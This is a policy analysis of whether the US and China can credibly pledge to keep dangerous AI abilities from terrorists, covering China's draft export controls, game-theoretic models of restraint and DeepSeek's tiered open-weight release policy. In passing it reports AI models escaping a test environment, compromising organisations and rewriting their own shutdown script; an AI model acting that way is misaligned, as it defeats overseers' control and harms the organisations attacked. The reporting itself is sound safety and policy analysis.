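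The ministries accepted comments until 15 November, as IT之家's *商务部、科技部拟修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》，增列部分人工智能、生物医药、光伏技术* (2026) notes. They do not appear to have published a final catalogue since, so the bans, licences and exemptions remain proposals. ChinaTalk points out that the wait gives a developer with a large model nearly ready a reason to publish it before the rules become final, because public technology would be exempt, and that the developer could save time by testing the model less.

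### Denying attackers or keeping an asset

The ministry's answers contain the closest Chinese counterpart to Bessent's statement in May. The ministry warns that non-state actors or malicious entities might harm national security and the common security of humanity if they obtained technology such as AI that writes malicious code by itself. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman had not mentioned non-state actors in May, but Chinese specialists were already familiar with the subject. In March, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University report on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, included a chapter on whether China and the United States could contain it.

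The bans fit that purpose fairly well. Beijing gains little from sales of malicious-code generators abroad, and it would not let companies export them even under licence. The biomedical part of the list fits too. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) reports that the list would ban the export of technology for certain genetic changes to pathogens and for some gain-of-function work, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The exceptions for ordinary drug development would not apply.

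The restrictions on leading models look more like protection for a national asset. They appear in the same catalogue as methods for making solar cells, which are of no use to terrorists. A company would have to register if a foreign owner took control of its technology. ChinaTalk connects this to Manus, a Chinese agent startup that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing had the deal reversed. Worldwide use and training efficiency indicate commercial strength, but they are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

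The clearest evidence is the ministry's promise to remove technologies from the list once they are outdated or no longer advanced. This makes sense for an asset, which loses value as competitors catch up. But an ability to write exploits is just as useful to a criminal after ten better models have appeared, and may be more useful because by then it runs on cheaper machines. A model that dropped from ninth place to eleventh could therefore lose its restriction just as it became more affordable to run. In Toner's terms, the ranking test follows the frontier, whereas denying a dangerous ability to terrorists requires a rule about a fixed level of capability.

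Commentators have also noticed the economic motive. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary favourable to Beijing, calls the listed technologies the country's core family property and welcomes them as bargaining chips against American chip controls. TeamT5's Charles Li told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' hacking ability as a strategic asset.

Chinese leaders may not distinguish between keeping a model from terrorists and keeping it from Meta. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. If he still thinks so, officials need not choose between the two aims. But the aims require different decisions about open releases. Someone worried about terrorists would scrutinise publication most closely, which the ministry proposes to approve automatically.

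Negotiators could still use the draft to seek a promise from Beijing to keep specialised attack tools from leaving the country. Beijing already intends to do this, and the promise would do little harm to Chinese industry. It would not cover the downloadable general models that hackers used in 2026. The registration system might be more useful than the bans, since a government must know about releases beforehand to keep any promise about them. As of July, the United States had no equivalent requirement for open models.

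American officials would have reason to be suspicious if Beijing presented the model restrictions as its contribution to fighting terrorism. They could ask whether the controls would still apply to a dangerous model with no commercial value. The draft's entry for large models would not cover a small model outside the top ten, so officials would need another ground for listing it. Washington's threats of sanctions are open to the same suspicion.

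### What developers held back

Some Chinese companies have begun to limit their releases, although the government has not required it. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, so customers could not download the full version. Tencent had reduced the hacking capabilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. All three companies had also worked to improve their models' cyber defence.

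The reporters present these changes as a response to the October draft, which is plausible, but each company also had other reasons. Alibaba had already kept an earlier flagship, Qwen3-Max, closed, and it earns money by selling hosted access. The draft adds to that incentive, because a company that only sells access to a restricted model doesn't need a licence. Moonshot had reason to repair its reputation after Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, although the model did not go on to attack other organisations' websites.

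Tencent released Hy4 only weeks after the draft appeared, and retraining such a model on filtered data would normally take longer. So Tencent had probably either planned the change earlier or adjusted the finished model late. A late adjustment would be less reassuring, because attackers who have the weights can usually undo it. Even careful filtering is probably less effective for hacking than for biology. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told the reporters that leaving offensive material out of training was a good balance of cost and effect, "but it's not perfect".

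Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI employee, gave a reason unrelated to export law. He expected the hacking ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", to become strong enough for people to do real harm with them. If other developers agree, some of this restraint may continue even if the ministries weaken or abandon the draft.

When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, it chose to wait two weeks between announcing the model and publishing the weights. It spent that time on security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. The published model could still write exploits, and two weeks is enough to alert a software company but seldom enough for every user to install a fix.

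These are a few prominent cases among many. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 Chinese models and found that developers had published safety results for 3.6 percent of them, or about 31. Some developers may have tested other models privately, and many models are too weak to need elaborate tests. Even so, most Chinese releases have no published results that Washington or a bank could use to judge how dangerous they are.

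### Whether Beijing still opposes limits

In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both governments had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. By the end of the year this was only partly true. Washington had threatened Chinese companies but left American developers free to publish. Beijing had taken the bigger step of drafting rules for its own companies, but proposed to allow open releases with little scrutiny.

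Beijing now wants some limits, so the claim that neither government does is out of date. China's Commerce Ministry has said publicly that some AI technology should not reach non-state actors, and it now expects advance notice of exports of listed models. In early November, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, said the commission was speeding up new safety standards for developers and wanted security built in during development.

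The narrower premise, that neither government will limit publication, still holds for weights. There is no public case of Beijing refusing an open release of a general model on safety grounds. As far as outsiders can tell, the companies that held something back did so voluntarily, as did DeepSeek when it set conditions in December for releasing its strongest weights, so a competitor could still choose differently.

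Webster thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests could lead Beijing to tighten control of open models. When he wrote in August, American and British testers had found that leading Chinese models were much worse at hacking than the best American ones, so Beijing could regard the danger as modest. GLM-5.3 has made that view harder to hold. A downloaded copy works as well against Chinese hospitals as against American ones, and China's controls on its own internet users would do little to stop an attacker abroad.

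## Whether the pledge is credible while releases continue

A model that helps someone attack a hospital in Ohio can also help them attack one in Sichuan, so both governments might be better off if nobody published it. But each government also benefits when its own companies publish models, and each can expect the other to be tempted to allow it, so their shared interest isn't enough to make a promise to prevent publication believable. As of December 2026, a promise to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists isn't credible, though a promise to guard closed models mostly is.

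### What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect its maker to keep. The maker must be able to keep it, the maker must gain by keeping it, and others must be able to see whether the maker does. The second and third conditions draw on *The Strategy of Conflict* by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980, first published in 1960), which examines how rivals can bind themselves when they don't trust each other.

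Schelling writes that enforcing a promise requires an authority that can punish and some way of telling whether punishment is due. No authority has that power over the United States and China, so if one breaks an agreement, the other can count only on punishments it can impose itself, such as abandoning the agreement. Even a guaranteed punishment would be useless if nobody could detect the breach.

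Governments can partly make up for the missing authority by making it harder to break their word. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, describes Schelling's solution as making it impossible or too damaging for a party to go back on a commitment. A law against publishing certain models would help a little, because repealing it would take time and attract attention. Bessent's remark in a television interview did almost nothing to make the pledge harder to abandon.

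A government can also have reason to keep its word if it wants future agreements. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling explains that many agreements hold only because someone who cheats now would lose later agreements worth more to him. He adds that people need promises only when an agreement leaves one of them an incentive to cheat. That makes a promise to guard closed models much easier to believe than one to stop the publication of open weights.

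### One permissive publisher is enough

Holding back dangerous models keeps them from terrorists only if every company able to build them does so. If every Chinese company withholds a dangerous model and one American company publishes an equally capable one, terrorists can download the American model. Tracking terrorists' finances is different, because if both countries spent money on it, each country's contribution would add to the other's.

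Economists call this a weakest-link public good, meaning something that benefits everyone but depends on whoever contributes least. A sea wall, for example, protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his 1983 paper on the idea, gives the formula

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here, xᵢ is how strictly publisher i withholds dangerous models, and X is how well terrorists are kept from getting them, a protection everyone shares. X is only as high as the lowest xᵢ among publishers able to build such a model. A small laboratory that can't build one can publish everything it makes without affecting X.

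In Hirshleifer's corrected diagram, each of two parties has a maximum it would contribute no matter how much the other gave, and the best outcome they can sustain is the lower of those maximums. If Washington wanted strict limits and Beijing wanted loose ones, American limits stricter than China's would drive customers away from American companies without denying terrorists anything.

The weakest-link rule's one advantage is that nobody can skimp on the public good and expect others to make up the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected less free riding under this rule than under others, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. But their players moved in sequence, which makes it easier to match a partner's contribution. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private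 Information*, found that when players know only their own costs, there are several possible stable outcomes, and even the best is inefficient. Washington and Beijing are closer to this situation, because neither knows how much the other would give up by restraining its developers.

### A game with two publishers

A simple game shows when a promise of restraint would hold. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to let their developers publish a model with a new dangerous ability. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If only one country publishes, it gains 3 in customers and influence, and the other loses 1. If both publish, each gains 2. If both hold back, neither gains nor loses. If one or both publish, attacks using the published models also do harm h to each country.

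| | China publishes | China holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **US publishes** | 2 − h for each | US: 3 − h; China: −1 − h |
| **US holds back** | US: −1 − h; China: 3 − h | 0 for each |

If China publishes, the United States gets 2 − h by publishing and −1 − h by holding back, so publishing is better by 3 however great the harm, h. If China holds back, the United States gets 3 − h by publishing and 0 by holding back, so it should hold back only if h exceeds 3. The same holds for China. A country that holds back always gives up a benefit of 3, and it prevents the harm only if the other country holds back too.

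With h = 2.5, both countries publish and each ends up with −0.5, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a country certain of the other's restraint could still gain 0.5 by publishing. If h were below 2, both countries would do better when both published than when both held back, so they would have no reason to negotiate a limit.

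With h = 5, mutual restraint is stable because a country that broke it would get −2 instead of 0. Mutual publication is also stable because each country gets −3 but would get −6 if it alone held back. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) describes a similar game with one good and one bad stable outcome. The players' expectations of each other determine which outcome they reach, and neither player can get out of the bad one by acting alone.

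How much trust they need depends on the harm. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability p, its own restraint prevents an expected harm of p × h and costs 3. Restraint is therefore worthwhile when

p > 3/h

Each country must think the other more than 60 percent likely to hold back if h = 5, but only more than 30 percent likely if h = 10. A promise is most useful in this range because it can raise p. Myerson argues that moving from the bad outcome to the good one takes someone with the authority to change what everybody expects. Two presidents might change those expectations by announcing the same limit on the same day, but Trump and Xi did not do so at any of their three meetings in 2026.

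Repeated dealings could make restraint stable even with h = 2.5. Developers release new models every few months, so the two countries face the same choice again and again. Suppose each holds back until the other publishes, and from then on always publishes. A country that cheats gains 0.5 once and loses 0.5 in every later round. If it values each round δ times as much as the one before, it does better to keep its word when

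0.5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.5

which means that δ must be at least one half. Leaders who expect to deal with each other for years might well value the future that much. A leader who expects the competition to be decided soon would not, and Trump wrote in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a post quoted in German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

Schelling advises rivals who don't yet trust each other to practise on small bargains. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes the consultant George Chen, who similarly suggested in November that the two sides might build trust by starting with farm trade, which is easier than AI or chips. That might help, but soybean shipments are easy to count, so a country that delivers on them has not shown that it would keep a promise that is harder to check.

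### Which case officials think they are in

Officials in both countries act as though h is below 3 for open models. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in May that he did not want to "stifle innovation" and was looking for the most innovation together with the most safety. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November that AI was "almost completely good" and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". It also reports that Xi had proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Xi may have had only harmless models in mind, but the proposal doesn't suggest he thinks open releases are a serious danger to China.

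Neither side dismisses the danger entirely. In September, shortly before talks with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, Bessent said he expected to discuss "both open and closed weight models" (first reported by Curi and Caputo in *Scoop*, Axios, 2026; quoted in *Bessent says US open to discussing shared AI risks with China*, The Korea Times, 2026). Whatever he meant by "these models" in May, he was willing to discuss open ones with Beijing by September. The texts the two governments issued later that month did not mention open-weight models.

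In his November speech, Bessent warned that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His remarks about shared risks fit h = 2.5, where both sides would prefer restraint but each expects the other to take advantage of it. The two governments' policies on open releases would also fit h below 2, where restraint isn't worthwhile.

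McGuire, the former Biden official, thinks fear of falling behind drives Beijing much more than fear of non-state actors does. If he is right, Beijing would refuse a limit that slowed it down even if it took the danger from non-state actors seriously. His evidence is mainly the Geneva meeting and China's record on arms control. He wrote before China's October draft, which also cited non-state actors.

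A serious attack with a downloaded model could change how both governments act, because governments respond to the harm they expect. McGuire cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, after which Washington and Moscow agreed within about nine months on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He says their earlier nuclear talks had achieved nothing of substance, which overlooks the 1959 Antarctic Treaty's ban on nuclear explosions in Antarctica, but the crisis clearly made both governments more willing to agree. Loke and Casper, in The Wire China, expect that an incident with a powerful open model would cause a public backlash in both countries.

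The response to an attack would depend heavily on which country was hit. If hackers used a Chinese model to black out an American city, Washington would probably raise its estimate of the harm much more than Beijing would. It might then sanction the developer instead of proposing a joint limit.

After the incidents of summer 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an alert channel but continued to allow developers to publish model weights. The German Marshall Fund's account of the incidents includes models from OpenAI, Google and Moonshot that acted outside the intended scope of their tests, and Anthropic models that compromised three organisations. None of these cases involved terrorists with a downloaded model, so they are only weak evidence of how the governments would react to one that did.

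### What the game leaves out

Companies often decide to publish models before any official has considered the matter. DeepSeek's December policy, which TechNode describes, is the clearest case of a company setting limits first. Under the policy, DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It can publish a model that is less capable than the strongest open-weight one, but a model that matches or exceeds that one needs more analysis, protective measures and approval. At the highest of the three tiers, DeepSeek cannot publish the weights without documented evidence that the model is safely below the company's red lines.

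These limits are real, but they depend on how DeepSeek's models compare with those other companies publish. If a rival publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek could then release a model without the extra review it would previously have needed.

Restraint also gets harder as the number of capable publishers grows. Suppose six publishers could build the dangerous model, and each thinks every other one is 90 percent likely to hold back. The chance that all five others do so is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, just under the 60 percent that restraint requires with h = 5, so none of the six would hold back. If there were only two publishers, each would put the chance at 90 percent, and both would hold back. A company has even less reason to hold back than a country does, because most of the harm falls on other people.

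Neither Trump nor Xi controls publishers in other countries, such as the French company Mistral, which can decide to publish the weights of a model such as its Large 4. If there is a probability q that a developer in a third country will publish a comparable model whatever Washington and Beijing do, their restraint prevents an expected harm of only (1 − q)h. With h = 5, restraint is no longer worthwhile once q exceeds 40 percent. However, Mistral can undermine their restraint only if its model has the ability they are trying to deny. A good general model that is poor at hacking would not undermine a limit on hacking ability.

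Models already released have a similar effect, because h should include only the harm a new release adds. The more criminals can already do with GLM-5.3, the less reason either country has to hold back a slightly better model.

The two countries may also differ in how exposed they are to attacks. Suppose h is 5 for the United States and 2 for China. China would then publish whether or not the United States did, and the United States would do better to publish too. The payoffs would be −3 for the United States and 0 for China. Mutual restraint would be worth 3 to the United States, while China would need a benefit of just over 1 to resist publishing alone. The United States could in principle provide that benefit, perhaps by easing its chip controls. McGuire considers and rejects loosening those controls because the United States would have to rely on China's goodwill after helping it catch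 up.

The game also assumes that both countries gain equally from publishing. American companies already keep their strongest models closed, so the choice of whether to publish the most capable models is largely Beijing's. An equal limit on publishing would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, which gives Beijing another reason to suspect such a proposal.

Better defences could make restraint less stable. Schelling thought that a disarmament agreement might work better if it limited defensive weapons, because each side's people would then be hostages to the other. In this game, if hospitals and banks became better at resisting attacks and h fell from 5 to 2.5, neither country would keep a promise of restraint in a single round. That is no reason to neglect defence, because with h = 5 the countries could end up with 0 or −3 each, depending on whether they trusted each other, while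 with h = 2.5 they would each get −0.5 without needing trust.

### Whether others can see restraint

Limits on open releases are easier to check than most other limits on AI. Loke and Casper point out that anyone can test an open model without "blind trust". They are discussing models that companies have already published, but openness also makes it easier to check whether a country is holding models back as promised. If a Chinese company openly published a model that Beijing had promised to withhold, American officials could find out within hours, without inspectors in China.

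Schelling recommended tying promises that nobody can check directly to something that can be observed. A politician who bribes a voter can't see how the voter marks a secret ballot, so he may have to make the payment depend on winning the election. Similarly, Washington and Beijing can see whether a company has published a model's weights, even though they can't see whether terrorists have acquired an ability.

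R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the United States should talk to China but sign nothing, because limits that are hard to check favour whoever breaks them. It cites two kinds of breach. Japan openly withdrew from the Washington naval treaties in 1934 and built warships freely, while the other signatories had planned their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly developed biological weapons on a huge scale.

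An open release that broke a US–China agreement would be more like Japan's withdrawal, but the other side could respond much faster. A navy takes years to build, whereas a company that has held back a model still has the weights and could publish them the same day. Doing so would help the company compete for customers, but it would not cut off terrorists' access again, since they could then download two dangerous models instead of one.

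The Soviet example is the more serious warning, because weights can also spread in secret. A company might give them to a single customer, or a government might pass them to a militia it supports. A thief who copied a closed model would have no reason to announce it. In each case, public websites would look the same as if everyone had kept the agreement. If the weights later appeared anonymously on a file-sharing site, people could not tell from the file alone whether the developer had released them or someone had stolen them.

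The alert channel could help if a government knew of a theft and was willing to admit it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on 19 November that the two sides had yet to settle how the channel would work.

Officials can find a published file quickly, but learning what the model can do takes longer, as it did with GLM-5.3. A promise not to publish "dangerous" models would therefore lead to disputes over which models qualified. Schelling warned that rivals may have to give up some attractive agreements because they can't define the terms in a way that anyone could check objectively.

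### Applying the three conditions

Bessent's statement could be a promise about closed weights, hosted services, or dangerous abilities from any source. Some of these promises are much more believable than others.

| What the governments promise to keep from terrorists | Can they keep the promise? | Do they gain by keeping it? | Can others see whether they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights of closed models | Mostly | Yes | Seldom, since theft and private transfers are secret |
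| Use of hosted services | Partly | Yes, at some cost to companies | Partly, through test accounts and reports of misuse |
| Dangerous abilities from any source | Not if they are already public; possibly for new ones | Only if they expect great harm | Yes for publication, no for private transfers |

The pledge is believable for closed weights, even though outsiders can rarely check whether it is kept. Anthropic would lose a great deal if someone stole Claude Mythos, and neither government wants terrorists to have it. Nobody involved has much incentive to cheat, so in Schelling's terms they hardly need a promise. The main exception is a government that steals a model and gives it to an armed group it supports.

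A promise about hosted services is believable if it is a promise to try, because companies can't catch every false account or stolen key. Stricter checks also annoy honest customers, so companies may prefer not to look too closely, and a government might prefer not to make them. Each government could partly check the other's companies by having testers pose as attackers and seeing whether the companies close the testers' accounts.

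The promise about abilities fails the first condition for anything that published models can already do, because nobody can recall the weights. The two governments might be able to keep it for new abilities. Beijing could use its registration system to stop a release, but Washington would probably need a new law, which the courts might strike down. The promise also fails the second condition for now, because neither government acts as though the harm from open releases outweighs what it gains from them.

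Verification is not the main obstacle to a promise about new abilities, because both governments would soon know if a company openly published a model that the promise ruled out. However, neither government appears to have forbidden developers to publish such a model.

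## Limits on release that both governments might accept

A joint limit on publication could borrow much from the conditions DeepSeek has set for its own models, but it would have to drop DeepSeek's practice of measuring danger against what competitors have already released. Both governments could probably accept common tests and a short delay before release to give defenders time to prepare. Most stricter limits would hurt Beijing more than Washington, and many would stop only attackers without much money or skill.

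### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy, in which it promised to keep releasing open weights. Before each release, it will compare the new model with the strongest model anyone can download at the time and with the leading closed models available through an API. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it makes these comparisons separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Antipov (2026), in *Даже DeepSeek испугалась собственных нейросетей. Самые мощные могут больше не увидеть свет*, points out that a model with modest general scores can therefore reach the top level if it is exceptionally good at hacking.

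| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard checks |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, protective measures, approval by the company's ethics committee, and consideration of a staged release |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented margin of safety, and the committee's approval |

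A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that if DeepSeek can't show that a model is sufficiently below that level, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities. DeepSeek could still sell access to the model through its website, because it approves hosted access and downloadable weights separately.

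Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will also test it without the filters that protect its online service. Tests run only with the filters on can miss much of a model's problem behavior. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 percent with them.

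Testing a model with its filters off is still a weaker test than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, when it retrained copies of the model for misuse. A model can still refuse requests when the filters are off, but an attacker can remove those refusals cheaply. Unless DeepSeek also retrains its models this way, it will not learn what a determined user can do with them.

### A margin that the company judges itself

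Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains the margin of safety as the distance between the risk that remains after protective measures and the limit the company considers unacceptable:

margin = R_limit − R_remaining

DeepSeek estimates the remaining risk, sets the limit, and decides how large a margin is enough. Because it relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers, two companies could follow the same procedure honestly and reach opposite decisions about the same model. As ChinaTechNews notes, DeepSeek also does not promise to publish the full analysis for its most capable models.

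The policy does include some internal checks. The ethics committee has at least seven members, and the teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that release them. DeepSeek will also publish a statement with each new model, giving the risks it assessed and its reasons for releasing the model.

This is a clear improvement on DeepSeek's record. The company did not appear to have done any safety testing before it released V3.2 in December 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral.

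Outsiders can challenge DeepSeek's judgment once the weights are public. The Chinese company Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's version 4.1 and found large safety improvements, but also cases in which the model prioritized finishing a task over following its restrictions. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said in the Global Times article *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that open-weight models are easier for independent researchers to examine than closed ones. But if such a test showed that DeepSeek had overestimated its margin, DeepSeek could not recall the model. A joint rule would therefore work better if developers had to give their analysis to a government testing body before uploading the weights.

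### How two companies can climb past a danger level

DeepSeek's levels depend on what other companies have released, so the same model can need strict review one year and almost none the next. Suppose companies A and B both use these levels and, on an invented scale, a hacking score of 100 means a model can guide a beginner through a complete attack.

| New open model | Its score | Best open model before it | Best closed model | Level |
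|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | 75 | 66 | 90 | L2 |
| B's first | 84 | 75 | 98 | L2 |
| A's second | 93 | 84 | 106 | L2 |
| B's second | 102 | 93 | 114 | L2 |
| A's third | 101 | 102 | 122 | L1 |

Each company's models score well below the best closed model, so neither company reaches L3, yet B's second model passes the danger level. A can then publish a model that scores 101 under the standard checks. The same model would have been at L3 at the start of the sequence, because the best closed model then scored only 90.

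A company can't raise the level of the best open model with L1 releases, because an L1 model is by definition weaker than one already available. The level rises through L2 releases. The red-line analysis could stop that rise, but only if the company has drawn its red line at 100 and would recognise a model that crossed it.

Nothing would stop a developer with no red line from releasing increasingly capable open-weight models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for judging gpt-oss against "a moving target", without outside oversight. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

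A relative rule is partly sensible, because withholding a model usually protects nobody if terrorists can already download a stronger one. The exception is a weaker model that is much cheaper to run. The hackers who used ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models over stronger ones, so a model at L1 could do more harm than one at L2 that few attackers can afford.

The comparison with closed models also depends on the choice of test. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 equalled Claude Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but was far behind it at building exploits. If Z.ai had applied DeepSeek's policy, it could have put GLM-5.3 at L3 based on finding flaws or at L2 based on building exploits.

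### Fixed thresholds

A fixed capability threshold would stay the same even if a competitor published a stronger model. American developers already use such thresholds. In August 2024 the research organisation METR compared AI companies' published safety policies and found that all of them included thresholds for dangerous abilities. By the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but none of the twelve was Chinese.

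These policies are too weak to simply copy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of them and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would score 54 percent, compared with a median of about 18 percent.

American developers also keep most of their strongest models closed, so when one crosses a threshold they can respond with better monitoring and tighter access. Neither measure works once the weights are published, so a fixed threshold for open weights has to mean that the developer withholds them, at least for a while. OpenAI came close to such a rule with gpt-oss, although it also used the relative argument that a comparable open model already existed.

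Even rules with fixed thresholds can contain relative exceptions. In a template for company policies based on the European Union's code of practice, METR (2025) exempts a model from one set of security measures for unreleased weights if it is less capable than an open-weight model on the market. As open models improve, developers may stop applying these measures to more of their older closed models. The exception makes sense for general abilities that anyone can get by downloading an open model, but a closed model that is weaker overall might still be better at biology.

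A fixed threshold also needs a test with enough attempts. Kimi K3 completed AISI's long network attack once in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would have a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing all ten attempts, and so of passing a rule that allowed no successes. Over 50 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.5 percent. AISI estimated that one long run with GLM-5.2 would cost $46. At that price, 50 attempts would cost $2,300, a trivial sum for a company that trains large models.

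The harder problem is that a fixed capability gets cheaper to achieve every year, as Toner points out, so almost every new model would eventually cross the threshold and open releases of useful models would stop. Neither government would accept that. They could agree that the threshold would rise only when defenders had shown that the ability no longer did much harm, not when a competitor released a model. Defenders might show, for example, that hospitals and banks could resist attacks by a model at the old limit.

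### Five other limits

The two governments could combine a threshold with other limits, or start with limits that don't require them to agree on what is too dangerous to release. The entries below are judgements.

| Limit | Whom it would stop | Cost to Washington | Cost to Beijing | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before publication | Nobody for long | Small | Moderate | Compare public dates |
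| Removal of named abilities | Beginners, mainly in biology | Small | Small for biology, large for hacking | Retrain and test the published model |
| Certification before hosting | Casual downloaders | Moderate | Large if Americans certify | See what platforms offer |
| Checks on processor rental | Groups that need a very large model | Small | Moderate | Pose as a suspicious customer |
| Common tests | Nobody directly | Small | Small | Repeat the test |

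**Staged release.** A developer could give defenders early access and publish the weights after an agreed period. Moonshot and Z.ai waited about two weeks or less before publishing Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. According to Asia Society, the US order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. This voluntary scheme reportedly doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web.

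Delays this short don't help defenders much. With the illustrative rates from Commey's model, the chance that defenders finish their repairs in time is:

| Delay | Defenders need six months on average | Defenders need three months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | 14% |
| 30 days | 15% | 27% |
| 90 days | 35% | 57% |
| Six months | 52% | 74% |

A ninety-day delay before releasing the weights looks like a reasonable compromise for a model that crosses a threshold. The developer could sell hosted access in the meantime, which might raise its income, though Chinese companies short of chips would struggle to serve the demand. American companies would lose little because they seldom release the weights of their strongest models.

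The governments would also have to agree on which defenders get early access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but MacCarthy and Schonander report that none was Chinese and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Beijing would have little reason to delay Chinese models for the benefit of American banks if Chinese banks had no early access to American models. Each government could name its own defenders, and developers could give them hosted accounts instead of copies of the weights, so that no defender could leak the weights.

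**Removal of named abilities.** A joint list of abilities to remove from open-weight models could begin with biology, because filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking. Few customers need a general chatbot that knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Either government could check compliance by trying to train the knowledge back into a model, preferably before its weights are published.

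**Certification before hosting.** *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that a neutral body set safety standards for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of control, and that authorised auditors test models against them. Cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face could then host a foreign open model only if it had passed American certification. China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one.

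This would make a dangerous model harder to find, but people could still use Chinese download sites or share files directly. The platforms would also have to decide whether to certify modified copies. At $1,000 a test, certifying the more than 100,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models would cost over $100 million. A platform could certify only the originals, but then it might go on hosting copies altered to stop refusing harmful requests, which an attacker would want most. Özcan and colleagues count thousands of these copies on Hugging Face.

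American companies would bear some of the burden. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for over a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Beijing would have a more serious objection. MacCarthy wants the tests to apply to every model, but the hosting rule he describes applies to foreign ones, so an American developer could upload an equally dangerous model without the certificate. Chinese officials would also remember that in October Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products, citing data security and other risks, as Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* reports. They might accept certification if it applied to all models and either country's testers could issue it.

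**Checks on chip rental.** Firms that rent out AI chips could verify the identity of anyone who wants enough of them to run a very large model. If the checks applied to anyone renting eight or more chips at once, they would cover Kimi K3, which needs at least sixteen in practice. Most students and small businesses would be unaffected. Splitting the order between several firms would not help an attacker much, because the chips must exchange data quickly. However, an attacker could evade the checks by using someone else's account, and the checks would not cover models that run on a home computer.

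Washington already wants closer supervision of chip rentals, but for a different reason. McGuire calls Chinese companies' remote use of American chips a loophole in export controls. Beijing would reject identity checks meant to catch terrorists if they also revealed to American officials which Chinese companies were renting chips in Singapore. Each government could instead require its own firms to make the checks, and share with the other government only the names of people it suspected of planning attacks. Undercover testers could find out whether a firm asked them questions, but not whether it asked every customer.

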